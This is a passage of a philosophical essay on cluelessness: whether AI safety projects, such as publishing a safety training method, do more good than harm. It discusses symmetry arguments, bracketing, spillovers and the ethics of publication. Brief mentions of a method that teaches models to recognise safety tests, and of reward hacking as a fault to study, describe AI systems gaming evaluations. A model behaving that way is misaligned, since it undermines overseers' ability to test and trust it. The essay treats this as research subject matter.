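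DiGiovanni answered that many of these were cases of coarse awareness. People knew in outline that warnings about AI might backfire, but gave the risk too little weight because they hadn't pictured the specific ways it could happen. This is plausible, but it makes his historical evidence much less distinctive. Almost any bad forecast looks like coarse awareness afterwards, because the forecaster failed to picture in detail what actually happened. Some of those errors would call only for better estimates of known risks.

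RLHF fits West's description better than DiGiovanni's. If Habryka's memory is right, Christiano knew about the possible harm before ChatGPT and may have underestimated it. RLHF isn't a clear reversal either, because people still disagree about whether it did more harm than good.

*Unawareness as a computational constraint* suggests that people in such cases had not done the reasoning needed to combine facts they already had. If so, more thinking would help, and AI systems might do some of it. But people who know their reasoning is unfinished still don't know what they will conclude.

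Another participant thought effective altruism was too young to provide good examples and suggested looking back a thousand years. The alchemists who discovered gunpowder were looking for a way to live forever and could hardly have imagined modern warfare, which makes this a much better example of an outcome nobody had conceived of. Even so, the harm depends on how much later somebody else would have discovered gunpowder, the same counterfactual problem that makes RLHF so hard to judge. West found such examples less compelling than they first appear, partly because studies of historical persistence tend to find weaker effects than people expect. He agreed that a lack of past reversals wouldn't rule out future ones.

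A history of reversals would also not be enough on its own to remove a project's sign. Suppose that publishing looks good today, that n important considerations remain undiscovered, and that each has an independent probability f of reversing the verdict. The verdict will end up where it started if the number of reversals is even, and the probability of that is

½ × (1 + (1 − 2f)ⁿ)

If f is 20% and n is 5, this comes to about 54%. With ten considerations left, it is about 50.3%. Frequent reversals make today's verdict very weak evidence, but as long as f is below one half, the verdict is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong. An orthodox Bayesian would still act on it, unless the later considerations also involve much larger stakes. DiGiovanni's argument requires that it be reasonable to think today's verdict is more likely wrong than right. Past reversals don't establish that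 unless they were much more frequent than any of his examples suggest, so he has to rely on the claims that people notice a biased selection of considerations and that nobody knows the direction of the bias.

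## General arguments that safety work is good on balance

Some people accept that nobody can add up all the effects of a safety project, but think there are general reasons to expect the total to be positive. These reasons concern effects nobody has thought of, the value of survival, the people who will come later, and the likely size of spillovers.

### Do unknown effects cancel out?

William MacAskill argues that an act's chance of doing unforeseen harm and its chance of doing more good than expected cancel out, leaving the effects we can estimate. Nate Soares reasons similarly about rare surprises. If he has no idea what they will look like and no reason to think they favour one answer, he becomes less certain but doesn't change his estimate. DiGiovanni quotes both as examples of the symmetry argument. But MacAskill was talking about changes in who gets born over thousands of years, and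 Greaves also thinks a principle of indifference works for such effects.

In other cases, it is much harder to believe that long-term effects are symmetric. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, say it would be a "striking coincidence" if these effects usually balanced. Even someone deciding whether to get up early can think of ways it might matter in the long run, such as getting more work done and influencing more people. The difficulty comes from having too many such considerations about the future.

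Symmetry also breaks down when people learn something. Suppose the AI team believes there are twenty equally important considerations it hasn't thought of, and expects half to favour publishing and half to count against it. It then discovers that its method teaches models to recognise safety tests, which counts against publishing. What this implies about the other nineteen considerations depends on what the team believed before.

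- If it was sure that there were exactly ten on each side, ten of the remaining considerations favour publishing and nine count against. The unknown considerations now favour publishing by one.
- If it thought that either 70% or 30% of all considerations count against, and that these were equally likely, the discovery raises the probability of the gloomier figure to 70%. The expected share against is now 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, so the unknown considerations count against publishing by about three.

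Both teams started with a perfect balance and lost it. A team unsure which description fits could restore the balance only by giving the first description about three times the weight of the second, and it has no evidence for that ratio. People who work on AI safety have already found many ways it could backfire, so they can't claim to be as ignorant as symmetry requires.

Even if the unknown effects did cancel, the team would still have its estimate of the known ones, which ran from −0.006 to +0.018.

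### Treating the known effects as a sample

A more modest argument is that the considerations we know about are at least some guide to the ones we don't. Its defenders can admit that the known considerations are a biased sample, but say that since nobody knows the direction of the bias, we should treat it as zero on average. DiGiovanni replies that having no idea how the biases balance is not evidence that they cancel out.

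One bias does seem to have a known direction. DiGiovanni observes that altruists often find reasons to lower their estimates of a project's intended benefits, perhaps more often than they find reasons that directly reverse the project's sign. For example, people who wanted to help the United States win the AI race already knew that this might make competition with China more dangerous. Some of them have since become less sure that an American project would be much better than a Chinese one, so the benefit they expect has shrunk while the danger remains.

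Suppose a project is estimated to reduce risk by 0.010 percentage points and increase it by 0.008, for a net reduction of 0.002. If the benefit turns out to be 30% smaller, the project instead increases risk by 0.001 percentage points. A project with a benefit ten times its harm would still reduce risk after the same correction. Extrapolation therefore works best when the benefit and harm differ greatly in size, which they do not for RLHF.

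### Strategies that worked before

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, imagines an effective altruist in 1800. This person couldn't have foreseen much about our world, but might have guessed that it was important to promote peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that benefit everyone. Those guesses still look good two centuries later, so perhaps the same strategies are good now.

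DiGiovanni thinks this is weak evidence. Peace and reflection helped through familiar social and economic forces over two hundred years, whereas the far future may depend on something like how superintelligent AIs colonise space. The verdict also depends on the standard. Philosophical reflection improved human welfare, but many people in 1800 would have thought saving immortal souls far more important, and by that standard modern philosophy was a disaster.

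Paul Christiano made a related objection to inferring from the benefits of past progress that faster progress is good for the very long run. Better technology improves people's lives at the time and helps them develop still better technology. He says that once we know this is why progress and welfare have risen together, the historical pattern provides no further evidence, and that the mechanism can't continue forever because progress must eventually slow down. Replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century more pleasant, but the same events would then have followed a hundred years sooner.

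For the AI team, the obvious strategy with a good record is to publish scientific results openly. This has worked well largely because it speeds up a field, but the team is worried about speeding up AI. The strategy's past success would be a reason to publish only if sharing this result sped up safety work more than it sped up the rest of the field.

### Short arguments and long chains

*Beware brittle arguments* (Christiano 2013) defends a presumption in favour of broad improvements such as economic growth. Christiano thinks objections to such improvements, for example that growth might do harm by increasing meat consumption or accidents, are usually weak because they concern particular drawbacks and depend on several uncertain claims.

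Christiano used this kind of argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had suggested that slower economic growth might make AI safer. Yudkowsky thought that safety research needed more time and was harder to divide among many people than AI research in general. Christiano split the argument into five claims, thought none of them deserved a probability above one half, and put the chance that all five were true below 1%. Yudkowsky called this an "unpacking fallacy". He said that anyone can make an event look improbable by listing the steps on one path to it and ignoring the other paths, and that someone could have done this with the moon landing.

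The number of paths matters. Suppose each effect of a project has m possible further effects, and each link has a probability p of holding. There are mᵏ chains of k steps, each with a probability of pᵏ, so the expected number of k-step effects that occur is (mp)ᵏ. If p is one half and m is 3, this number is 1.5 for one step, 2.25 for two and about 3.4 for three. Each long chain is unlikely, but together the long chains matter more than the short ones. DiGiovanni likewise argues, without numbers, that simple effects dominate only if the complex ones cancel out or have a low total probability, and he sees no good reason to expect either.

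A preference for simple arguments doesn't clearly favour the team's paper. The argument that models are safer when they refuse dangerous requests is short, but so is the opposing argument that better products attract money, which speeds up AI. The paper's diffuse benefits take longer to explain, because it has to influence students, norms or regulators, and these then have to influence companies. Someone who distrusts long causal chains should therefore give less weight to much of what the team hopes to achieve.

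Thorstad and Mogensen defend simple rules on statistical grounds. A model's expected error on new cases is

irreducible error + bias² + variance

where bias is the tendency to err in one direction and variance is how much the predictions change when one fits the model to different data. Adding the driver's weight to a model of how long cars last, for instance, tends to make its predictions worse. Suppose a detailed model has no bias and a variance of 9, while a simple rule has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1. The simple rule wins, with an avoidable error of 5. If its bias were 4, its error would be 17 and the detailed model would win. Choosing between them requires actual outcomes to check them against, and Thorstad and Mogensen point out that nobody has observed the long-term effects even of getting up early.

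They also limit their conclusion to everyday decisions. Someone deciding when to get up should think only about the short term. Someone with $500 to give away should let a larger organisation decide or, failing that, use a rough model. But someone with $1 billion should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of the long-term effects. By that standard, a large safety programme would also need to model its long-term effects in detail rather than rely on the simple rule.

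Holden Karnofsky has argued that obeying common-sense morality often leads to unexpectedly good outcomes. *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?* asks why that success should carry over to the very long term. This objection is weaker when common-sense morality is used to avoid obvious wrongs, but people have no settled common-sense view about publishing a training method.

### Survival keeps options open

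Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a co-founder of the AI safety training programme ML4Good, objects that people can justify preventing extinction without estimating everything that will happen until the end of time. Extinction removes every option, including correcting our mistakes, while survivors can keep solving problems. The same reasoning applies to a permanent AI takeover that left people unable to change anything.

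This is a good reason to value survival, but not by itself a reason to support a particular project. The project's contribution through survival is

(change in the chance of survival) × (value of survival compared with extinction)

and the option-value argument is about the second factor. Survivors' options are valuable only if they are more likely to use them well than badly. A stable dictatorship could last for a million years without correcting anything. *Should we expect the future to be good* (2024), a critique of an argument by Christiano, notes that our expectations about the future affect our priorities. If we expect it to be good, we should focus more on surviving, and if not, more on preventing astronomical amounts of suffering. Segerie's claim about people's ability to correct mistakes is easier to defend than a forecast of total welfare, but it still depends on who has power after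 the danger passes.

DiGiovanni gives an example in which a project shifts ten percentage points of probability from AI takeover to benevolent human control, and one point from AI takeover to malevolent human control. Everyone agrees that benevolent humans are better than the AIs and that malevolent humans are worse. If g is how much better and l is how much worse, the net effect is 0.10g − 0.01l, which is negative if l is more than ten times g. If g is 0.5 and l is 1, the project is worth +0.04, but if g is 0.05 and l is still 1, it is worth −0.005. So agreement on which futures are better isn't quite enough to show that the project is good, though many people would be comfortable with a margin of ten to one.

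Segerie calls reducing the probability of extinction an empirical and tractable problem. That may be true of a project that fixes a specific dangerous fault, but the effect of more diffuse work is harder to determine. For example, people still disagree about whether RLHF raised or lowered the risk.

Some defenders of this approach add that the decisive events may be only years away, and so easier to foresee than the far future. DiGiovanni replies that if AI compresses a century of technological change into a decade, we are in the position of someone in 1900 trying to plan for 2000. Option value does give people a reason to treat lost time as a serious downside. Segerie favours a verified, mutual slowdown of AI development.

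### Leaving the problem to wiser successors

Even if nobody today can tell which projects are good, it may be good to help people who will know more. Capable, well-motivated successors can act on what they discover, so we don't have to predict it.

Segerie cites an assessment of 340 people who had attended ML4Good's short courses. About 186 of them now work in AI safety, and participants estimate that about half of this work would not be happening without the courses. This is equivalent to about 93 extra people and is good evidence that a short course can change careers. But the figures only measure how many people work in AI safety, and if the typical job raises risk overall through its indirect effects, adding 93 people makes things worse.

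DiGiovanni distinguishes conspicuous ways of building capacity, such as starting a movement or gaining influence over AI development, from quiet ones, such as saving money or doing research and sharing it selectively. The conspicuous ones can clearly backfire. A movement can draw attention to a dangerous technology, and helping the United States stay ahead in AI might strengthen liberal democracy but also make a loss of control more likely.

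His objections to the quiet options, such as saving money and doing research, are weaker. He suggests that a saver might inspire others to save when they should be paying for something urgent, and that research might draw the researcher's attention to a worse plan. He admits that these objections sound like nitpicks. These effects could still matter under his theory, but a team has much less reason to worry about them than about an industry race.

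The argument also assumes that successors will stay well motivated and that there will still be something for them to correct. OpenAI's early safety researchers were capable and worried about AI, and they helped build the technology behind ChatGPT. People disagree about whether that was a mistake, and the researchers' skill and concern are not enough to show that it wasn't.

### Small spillovers from a small field

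In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that we should expect safety research to account for only a small part of progress in AI capabilities. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, they aren't trying to speed up capabilities, and each additional person working at the same time adds less. He accepts that the details of a particular case can override this expectation, but complains that most critics don't engage with those details realistically. Oliver Habryka replied that he had been arguing about the details of RLHF for two years.

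The presumption is convincing for an average project. Suppose safety researchers make up 2% of the field and each contributes a quarter as much to capabilities as other researchers do. They then account for about 0.5% of capabilities progress, or less than two days' worth a year. If they work on 500 projects in that year, the average project speeds up AI by about five minutes. The same researchers may produce most of the field's safety progress, so the average ratio of safety benefit to capabilities spillover could be very good.

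An exceptional project can have a very different effect from the average one. Christiano guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, though not the top ten, and he attributes a few tenths of a percent of progress to that work. If 10,000 people were advancing AI in those years, the average person was responsible for 0.01% of progress, so his share was at least twenty times the average. By his estimate, he accelerated AI far more than most of the people who were trying to, even though he was a safety researcher without that aim.

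The AI team can't simply assume its project is average. It hopes many companies will adopt its method, and since commercial appeal drives adoption, unusually large benefits will probably come with unusually large spillovers. The presumption that safety work is good on balance is more justified for a project that interests only a few safety researchers.

A small spillover can also outweigh a small benefit. If each week of speed-up adds 0.002 percentage points of risk, an hour adds about 0.00001. A project that causes an hour of speed-up has to reduce risk by more than that to be good on balance, and nobody has measured how much the average safety project reduces risk.

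### Guesses slightly better than chance

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) agrees that unknown consequences are unlikely to cancel out and probably matter more than the ones we can assess. He still favours acting on a best guess, because he thinks such guesses probably beat chance, as geopolitical forecasts do.

The sizes of the gains and losses matter as well as how often the guesses are right. Suppose a team is right 51% of the time when it thinks a project is good, gaining G when it is right and losing L when it is wrong. The expected value is 0.51G − 0.49L, which is positive if G and L are equal but negative if L is just 5% larger than G. Safety work might well have many modest successes and an occasional large mistake, as RLHF may have been.

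Combining many people's opinions would help if their errors were independent. A majority of 1,001 independent judges, each right 51% of the time, would be right about 74% of the time. But AI safety researchers read the same essays, talk to the same people and often work for the same few companies, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

DiGiovanni doubts that the record of forecasting supports even a 51% success rate here. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting politics and world events, give probabilities for AI risks that differ by several orders of magnitude, even after long debate. A team has the harder task of judging whether one paper makes a catastrophe very slightly more or less likely.

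*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares worries about cluelessness to radical scepticism about the external world. If we could believe only what we can prove to a determined sceptic, we would believe almost nothing. Another critic compares the team to a chess player, who has a real reason to defend her king even if she has no idea what a grandmaster would do.

These replies are right that a reason can be good without being conclusive. But chess players have learned from many games that defending the king helps them win, and nobody has a comparable record of how safety papers affect the risk of catastrophe. A colleague who thinks publishing is harmful can also appeal to her own fallible judgement, so the team still needs a reason to trust its intuition over hers.

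### What evidence would help

The arguments differ in what they would achieve even if their premises were true.

| Argument | Would it give a diffuse project a sign if its premises held? | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown effects cancel | Only if the known effects already have one | Positive reasons to expect matching good and bad effects |
| Known effects are a fair sample | Yes, if they clearly lean one way | Past projects whose early lists of pros and cons predicted the later verdict |
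| Past strategies will work again | Yes | Signs that the same mechanism will operate in the new setting |
| Short arguments are more reliable | Only if the short arguments agree | Cases where they predicted indirect effects better than detailed models did |
| Survival keeps options open | No, it only makes survival valuable | For a sign, evidence that the project makes survival more likely |
| Capable successors will do better | Yes, if the project really produces them | Records of what trainees went on to do and how it affected risk |
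| Spillovers are small | Only if the benefits are larger | Estimates of both for individual projects, especially widely adopted ones |
| Guesses beat chance | Yes, if mistakes are not much larger than successes | Scored predictions about earlier safety projects, including the size of the errors |

Karnofsky has recommended "cluster thinking", which means consulting several models of the world and giving less weight to those that seem likely to be missing something. Perhaps many weak arguments for safety work could add up to a strong one. If each of the eight arguments independently multiplied the odds that a project is good by 1.2, even odds would become about 4.3 to 1, a probability of 81%. But several of them rely on the same judgement that the known effects are favourable. If all eight depended entirely on that judgement, together they would raise the odds no more than one of them would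 alone, and the probability would be about 55%.

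## How to choose a project when its sign is unclear

A team that finds none of the general arguments convincing still has to decide whether to publish its paper or keep it secret. Some philosophers and AI safety researchers have proposed ways to choose without knowing the sign of the total effect. The most developed is bracketing, in which the team bases its choice on the effects it can compare and sets aside those it is clueless about.

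### Two versions of bracketing

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with Mogensen's two charities. Bednets are worth 10 units to a child who would otherwise get malaria, and a wish is worth 1 unit to a seriously ill child. Future generations get −100 units if the world's resources run out and +50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor grants the wish. If the donor buys nets, suppose it could be anything from 10% to 80%.

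| Beneficiary | Bednets | Wish | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 | Bednets |
| Seriously ill child | 0 | 1 | Wish |
| Future generations | −70 to +35 | +5 | Unclear |
| Total | −60 to +45 | +6 | Unclear |

(The paper has a range of 30% to 80%. With those numbers the nets are never better for future generations than the wish, so their effect on that group isn't actually unclear. Lowering the bottom of the range repairs the example.)

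Bottom-up bracketing compares the options for each beneficiary separately. It drops anyone for whom neither option is at least as good as the other under every probability function, then adds up the effects on the rest. Here it drops future generations, and the total favors the nets by 10 to 1.

Top-down bracketing uses every group whose total can be compared between the options and that can't be enlarged without making the totals incomparable. One option ranks above another if it is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one. In this example the two children are the only such group, so the nets rank higher again. If one option is better for some of these groups and worse for others, top-down bracketing ranks neither above the other.

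### A dominance violation and a cycle

The two versions can disagree. Suppose that three people's welfare depends on an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Option | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 0 (total 11) | 1, 0, 10 (total 11) |
| B | 0, 0, 20 (total 20) | 0, 20, 0 (total 20) |

In one example, options A and B affect three people. B produces more total welfare whatever happens, but the first person is sure to do better under A, and either option could be better for each of the other two. Bottom-up bracketing ignores those two and picks A. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, which considers all three people because their total welfare under the two options can be compared, and picks B.

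The pseudonymous essay *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends picking A. It argues that if altruistic reasons come from individual people, only the first person has grounds to object to either choice. Mogensen answers that this depends on how we pick out individuals. If we use the name "Twiggy" for whoever would get 20 under B, then A is certain to be worse for Twiggy. The other two people are sure to lose 10 units between them under A, and not knowing which of them loses seems to me a poor reason to ignore that loss.

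Both versions can also rank options in a circle.

| Option | First person | Second person, if the event happens | Second person, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

A beats B because the first person gains and the effect on the second is unclear. B beats C for the same reason. But C beats A because the second person is sure to gain at least 8, which outweighs the first person's loss of 2. Someone who made a series of trades based on this ranking could end up with a slightly worse version of what they started with.

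Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first ruling out any plan that includes a step worse in total expected value than another available plan, then applying bracketing only to the plans that remain. They aren't confident this is the best solution, and they suspect it fails when people can gather information that changes which effects are comparable.

### Who counts as a beneficiary

Almost any choice changes who will be born, so it is hard to list who benefits. In the comments on Impartial Partially's essay, Jesse Clifton, one of the inventors of bracketing, imagines Alice, who will have a happy life if we choose A and never exist if we choose B. If not existing counts as zero welfare, Alice is better off under A and stays in the calculation. So does everyone else who would exist under only one of the choices, so bracketing fails to remove the far future as it was supposed to.

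*Impartial Partially* questions whether people who never exist have any level of welfare, but argues against dropping Alice in every case, since a terrible life would surely be a reason not to create her. Michael St Jules suggests matching Alice with a counterpart in the other outcome, perhaps by shared ancestry, so that the comparison becomes unclear and she drops out. *Impartial Partially* objects that inventing a counterpart defeats the purpose of a theory about individual people.

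The units could be regions of space and time instead of people. Clifton thinks this would give more guidance, but regions don't seem to matter morally. DiGiovanni, who also helped invent the approach, doubts that its best-motivated versions will guide many choices. Even bednets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

Whether a project looks good can also depend on how we group its effects. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, another essay from 2026, recommends starting with well-supported effects, such as saving children with malaria nets. A commenter points out that those children will eat animals. If we put the children in one group and all animals in another, the effect on animals is unclear, and donating nets looks good. If we put the animals that the children will eat in one group and everything else, including the children, in another, donating nets looks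 bad.

Bracketing proper is less open to this trick because it fixes the units before comparing anything. Top-down bracketing also requires considering every largest comparable group, including the inconvenient ones. The drawback is that the better project may differ from one group to another.

### Safety work that helps people now

Suppose the AI team's method stops chatbots from giving dangerous medical advice. Some users will clearly benefit, but an AI catastrophe might kill those same users within a few years. The team therefore can't set the catastrophe aside as a problem for future generations.

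On the unfavourable account, the project raises the risk by 0.006 percentage points. If the catastrophe would shorten a user's life by 50 years, the user's expected loss is 0.003 years, or about a day. A user who expects to gain more than a day of healthy life from better advice is better off on both accounts. It is unclear whether everyone else is better off.

If a hundred users each gain a week of life, and we consider only people alive today, both versions of bracketing recommend the project because of these gains, which total about two years of life. The eight billion people for whom the project's effect is unclear would together lose 24 million years on the unfavourable account, or gain 72 million on the favourable one. It is uncomfortable to base the decision on two years of life when the other effects could be so large, even though a defender of bracketing can say that those effects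 give no reason either way.

Toby Crisford raises a similar worry in the comments on Impartial Partially's essay. In his example, someone gets a tasty snack through an act that also leaves broken glass in the ground, where it will probably injure a person in a hundred years. The act also has unclear long-term effects that might benefit that person. Under bracketing, we would seem to ignore the effects on that person and choose the snack. Impartial Partially replies that if we can predict the injury, we probably aren't clueless about how the act affects the victim, and that there are other moral reasons not to leave glass lying around.

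Kollin and colleagues think that bracketing generally favours near-term causes, because we are usually more clueless about distant effects. We would then compare safety projects with bednets by their clear benefits, and most safety projects would do worse. Under bracketing, it could therefore be right for a safety team to publish its finished paper and for the team's funder to buy bednets next year.

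### Better than nothing, but not better than the alternatives

Maximality, under which one option beats another only if every probability function favours it, has odd consequences for people choosing projects. Suppose a software fix is worth +1 on each of two accounts of how AI will develop, and a campaign is worth −5 on the first and +10 on the second. The fix beats doing nothing and the campaign doesn't, yet the fix doesn't beat the campaign, because it is 9 units worse on the second account.

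DiGiovanni concludes that looking for "robustly positive" projects can be a mistake. If the fix is available, the team should do something, but it has no impartial reason to choose the fix over the campaign.

The fix's sign can even become unclear if the fix prevents the campaign, as in the earlier example of a project that hired a rival's staff. This could happen often in a small field where projects compete for the same researchers and donors. DiGiovanni's version assumes that the two groups can't coordinate. If they can, the fix could go ahead with other staff and keep its value of +1, so a funder has some reason to ask what new recruits would otherwise be doing.

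### What the 2026 competition added

Tremlett and Aldred (2026, *Announcing*) invited people to attack DiGiovanni's argument or explain what an impartial altruist should do if it is right. Their Cluelessness Critiques Competition drew 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won the first prize of $2,500, and Magnus Vinding and Impartial Partially shared second place (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges did not award the outlier prize, which offered up to $50,000 for a contribution that changed the debate, and said that the essays had not significantly changed their minds. The judges, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Mogensen, are well informed but hardly neutral, since all three have defended views of this kind.

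*Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (Thornley 2026) defends a rule like Mogensen's "liberal rule", which keeps only options that are best under at least one probability function. That excludes sharing the method with only a few companies, which wasn't best under any probability function. The table adds a fourth option, in which the team rolls a ten-sided die and publishes on a 1, 2 or 3.

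| Option | Favourable account | Unfavourable account |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | +0.018 | −0.006 |
| Keep quiet | 0 | 0 |
| Share with a few companies | +0.005 | −0.002 |
| Roll the die | +0.0054 | −0.0018 |

The die beats limited sharing on both accounts, so the team can rule out limited sharing, but not publishing or silence. Limited sharing loses because it keeps 28% of the benefit of publishing but 33% of the harm. If it kept a larger share of the benefit than of the harm, no die could beat it on both accounts. The team can test any compromise this way without assigning a probability to either account.

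Clifton objects that once the die has landed, the team will no longer prefer the result to limited sharing. He also thinks that being best under one function is only weak support for an option. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one function but terrible under another, under which it is better to leave and campaign for a pause. Thornley's shortcut for spotting bad options also failed. He had suggested rejecting a $5.00 donation if reflection could never lead someone to rank it above both $4.99 and $5.01, but he conceded to a commenter that the three might tie.

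In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) proposes replacing maximality's all-or-nothing verdict with a graded one. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The team's project, with a range of −0.006 to +0.018, scores 0.006/0.012, or 0.5, against doing nothing. Adding a sure benefit of 0.001 to the project raises the score to 0.58 but makes no difference under maximality.

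Clifton liked the idea but thinks the ends of such ranges are hopelessly vague. If the low end fell to −0.030, the project's score would be −0.25. A graded measure is therefore most useful when the team has some reason to trust the ends of its range.

### Choosing work with little spillover

A team can sometimes choose a project without settling whether speeding up AI is dangerous. A project's net benefit is B − hT, where B is its direct benefit, T is the number of weeks by which it speeds up AI, and h is the added risk per week. Suppose B is 0.010 percentage points and h is known only to lie between −0.001 and 0.005 percentage points per week. If the project speeds up AI by less than two weeks, its net benefit is positive for every value of h in that range.

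| Speed-up | Net reduction in risk if h is 0.005 | Net reduction in risk if h is −0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | −0.030 | +0.018 |
| Half a week | +0.0075 | +0.0105 |

If the speed-up is small enough, the project's sign is positive across the whole range. This is a good reason to choose work with little capability spillover, and the most useful of the practical rules for a team mainly worried about speed. But if h could be as high as 0.1 in the critical period, even a half-week speed-up is too much. The rule also doesn't address other harms, such as making a company complacent, and a project with no spillover may have no benefit either.

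Requiring a project to address a real failure makes its benefit, B, easier to estimate. Christiano argued for studying systems close to posing a risk because they can actually show faults such as reward hacking. A team that can reproduce a fault can test whether its method removes the fault, and can ask whether the developer would have fixed it anyway. But real faults often annoy customers, and fixing those will also sell more products, as RLHF did.

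### What to publish, and when

Some researchers have kept their work secret because of spillovers. According to *What just happened?*, MIRI made its research secret by default for this reason. As Richard Ngo understands it, a researcher known as Janus also knew about chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became mainstream, and didn't publicise it widely. Ngo admires both decisions, but doesn't estimate how much they slowed AI down.

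If another company would release the team's method in three months, withholding it prevents at most three months of spillover, and also delays other developers' safer models by three months. The sooner another company would release the method, the less the decision matters, but the team can't tell from this which choice is better.

The team may do better to publish its test scores, which regulators can use to demand a stricter standard, and hold back the training recipe. This helps if the recipe is what rivals lack, but much less if learning that the method works is enough to make them search for it, as may have happened with OpenAI's scaling laws.

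A company could also wait until others have found the method independently before publishing it. Publication would then do little to speed up the race among the leading companies, though it might still help smaller developers, which could be good or bad. In the meantime, outsiders couldn't check the work for mistakes.

### Combining projects

Two projects whose signs are unclear can be good as a pair, like Elga's two bets. Suppose the team's paper is worth +0.018 on the favourable account and −0.006 on the unfavourable one. A second project, which helps companies agree on safety rules, is worth −0.003 on the first account and +0.010 on the second. Together they are worth +0.015 and +0.004, so doing both is better than doing neither on both accounts. A funder who judged each grant separately could miss this.

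With these numbers, any amount of the second project between 0.6 and 6 times the original will do, so the funder doesn't need exact proportions. But it must know that the second project works when the first does harm. If both fail for the same reason, or on an account nobody has thought of, the hedge gives no protection.

Hedging also gives less guidance than it seems to. The pair is better than doing nothing, but it isn't better than the paper alone, because adding the second project makes things worse on the favourable account. Under maximality, the funder therefore has a reason to do something but no reason to prefer the pair to the paper alone.

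### Waiting and learning

Waiting can help when a team's beliefs are fragile. But when options are incomparable, thinking first can be unjustified even if it uses no resources and does no harm. DiGiovanni imagines someone who will otherwise take an unsigned action at a crucial moment. If they think first, they will find an action that is better than nothing but still not better than the unsigned one. With the earlier numbers, they would choose the fix instead of the campaign. Neither is better than the other, so they have no impartial reason to think first.

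DiGiovanni calls this picture oversimplified and allows that some other principle might justify the thinking. The conclusion also requires the team to know in advance that reflection can't produce anything better than the action whose sign is unclear, and real teams seldom know this. A more ordinary objection to waiting is that time may run out. If Christiano is right about the next three years, a five-year study won't help a team deciding today.

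### Public accountability

Ngo's proposals in *What just happened?* are aimed at people who fool themselves about counterfactuals. He compares arguing that one's own project is good on the margin to promising to ride a stock-market bubble and sell before it bursts. In both cases the result depends on other people making the same calculation, and those who try it make the bubble bigger.

He therefore advises researchers to choose as if they were deciding for a much wider group, because others may copy them and people who share their beliefs are likely to reason the same way. This answers the excuse that another safety researcher will build the project anyway. It doesn't show whether the project would do more good than harm, and if a thousand people make the same choice, they may do a great deal of either.

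Ngo also wants individuals to state publicly which beliefs their decisions rest on, and to say so when those beliefs turn out false or they change their minds. Ngo argues that if Dario Amodei had publicly discussed an intention for Anthropic not to advance AI capabilities, outsiders and employees could have responded better when the company began advancing them. Ngo prefers personal statements because group statements let everyone avoid responsibility.

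The AI team could easily follow this advice by writing, before it publishes, that it expects at least three companies without a comparable method to adopt the team's within a year, and expects no rival to shorten its safety tests in response. Anyone could check the first prediction and perhaps the second. If a prediction failed, the team would have a reason to handle its next paper differently, though a successful prediction wouldn't show that the paper had lowered the risk of catastrophe.

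Ngo thinks people who want to improve the world must sometimes give up money, prestige or power. He trusts people who criticise the powerful more than those who only give to charity. In the discussion, Jan Kulveit replies that the field notices the wrong people. Daniel Kokotajlo earned a reputation for integrity by leaving OpenAI and warning the public, but someone with the foresight never to join would not have had that audience.

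Another commenter answered that anyone who thinks AI may kill everyone should find it easy to turn down money for speeding it up. Kulveit thinks incentives gradually change what most people believe, until a well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful. If he is right, a written record made before the job offer is worth more than a sincere explanation afterwards.

Ngo says that research is robustly valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and comes from people of high integrity, and he asks readers to hold him to that standard. But Anthropic's work on induction heads aimed at scientific understanding, and other researchers used the idea to design a new architecture. Good motives and good science make a researcher easier to trust, but they don't limit how other people use the results.

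### Honesty, promises and refusing to take part

The argument from unawareness applies only to impartial altruism, as DiGiovanni's summary makes clear, and doesn't affect other reasons for acting. Thornley suggests first ruling out options that violate moral constraints, then choosing among the rest. For instance, the AI team should keep its promises to funders and shouldn't describe a commercial project as safety research to attract donors, whatever it believes about the far future.

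These rules can conflict. Someone who signed OpenAI's old agreement not to disparage the company may later have to choose between keeping a promise and warning the public. Refusing such an agreement at the start is easier than deciding afterwards which duty matters more.

A rule against contributing to anything one believes is dangerous gives a clear answer in some cases. An engineer who thinks that training a more powerful model would endanger lives shouldn't help to train it, even if the salary would pay for safety research. Impartial Partially makes a similar point with the broken glass example, that it is wrong to injure people without their consent even if one makes it up to them later.

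The rule needs limits. Almost everything we do changes who is born and so contributes to somebody's suffering, which means a ban on contributing to any harm would forbid almost everything. The rule is more plausible if it bans only contributing to harms that one can foresee and explain. It would then forbid people from training the dangerous model if they believe it is dangerous. The team's paper is a harder case, because any harm would come through the choices of investors and rival companies, and the team isn't sure there would be any.

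Such rules also cannot replace consequences entirely. In a comment under Tremlett and Aldred's announcement, Tremlett relays an unnamed competition judge's view that, under any plausible moral view, one should save two drowning children rather than one, all else being equal. Someone who holds such a moral view has to explain why the number of children saved matters but the unknowable effects of their later lives do not, which is the problem that bracketing was meant to solve.
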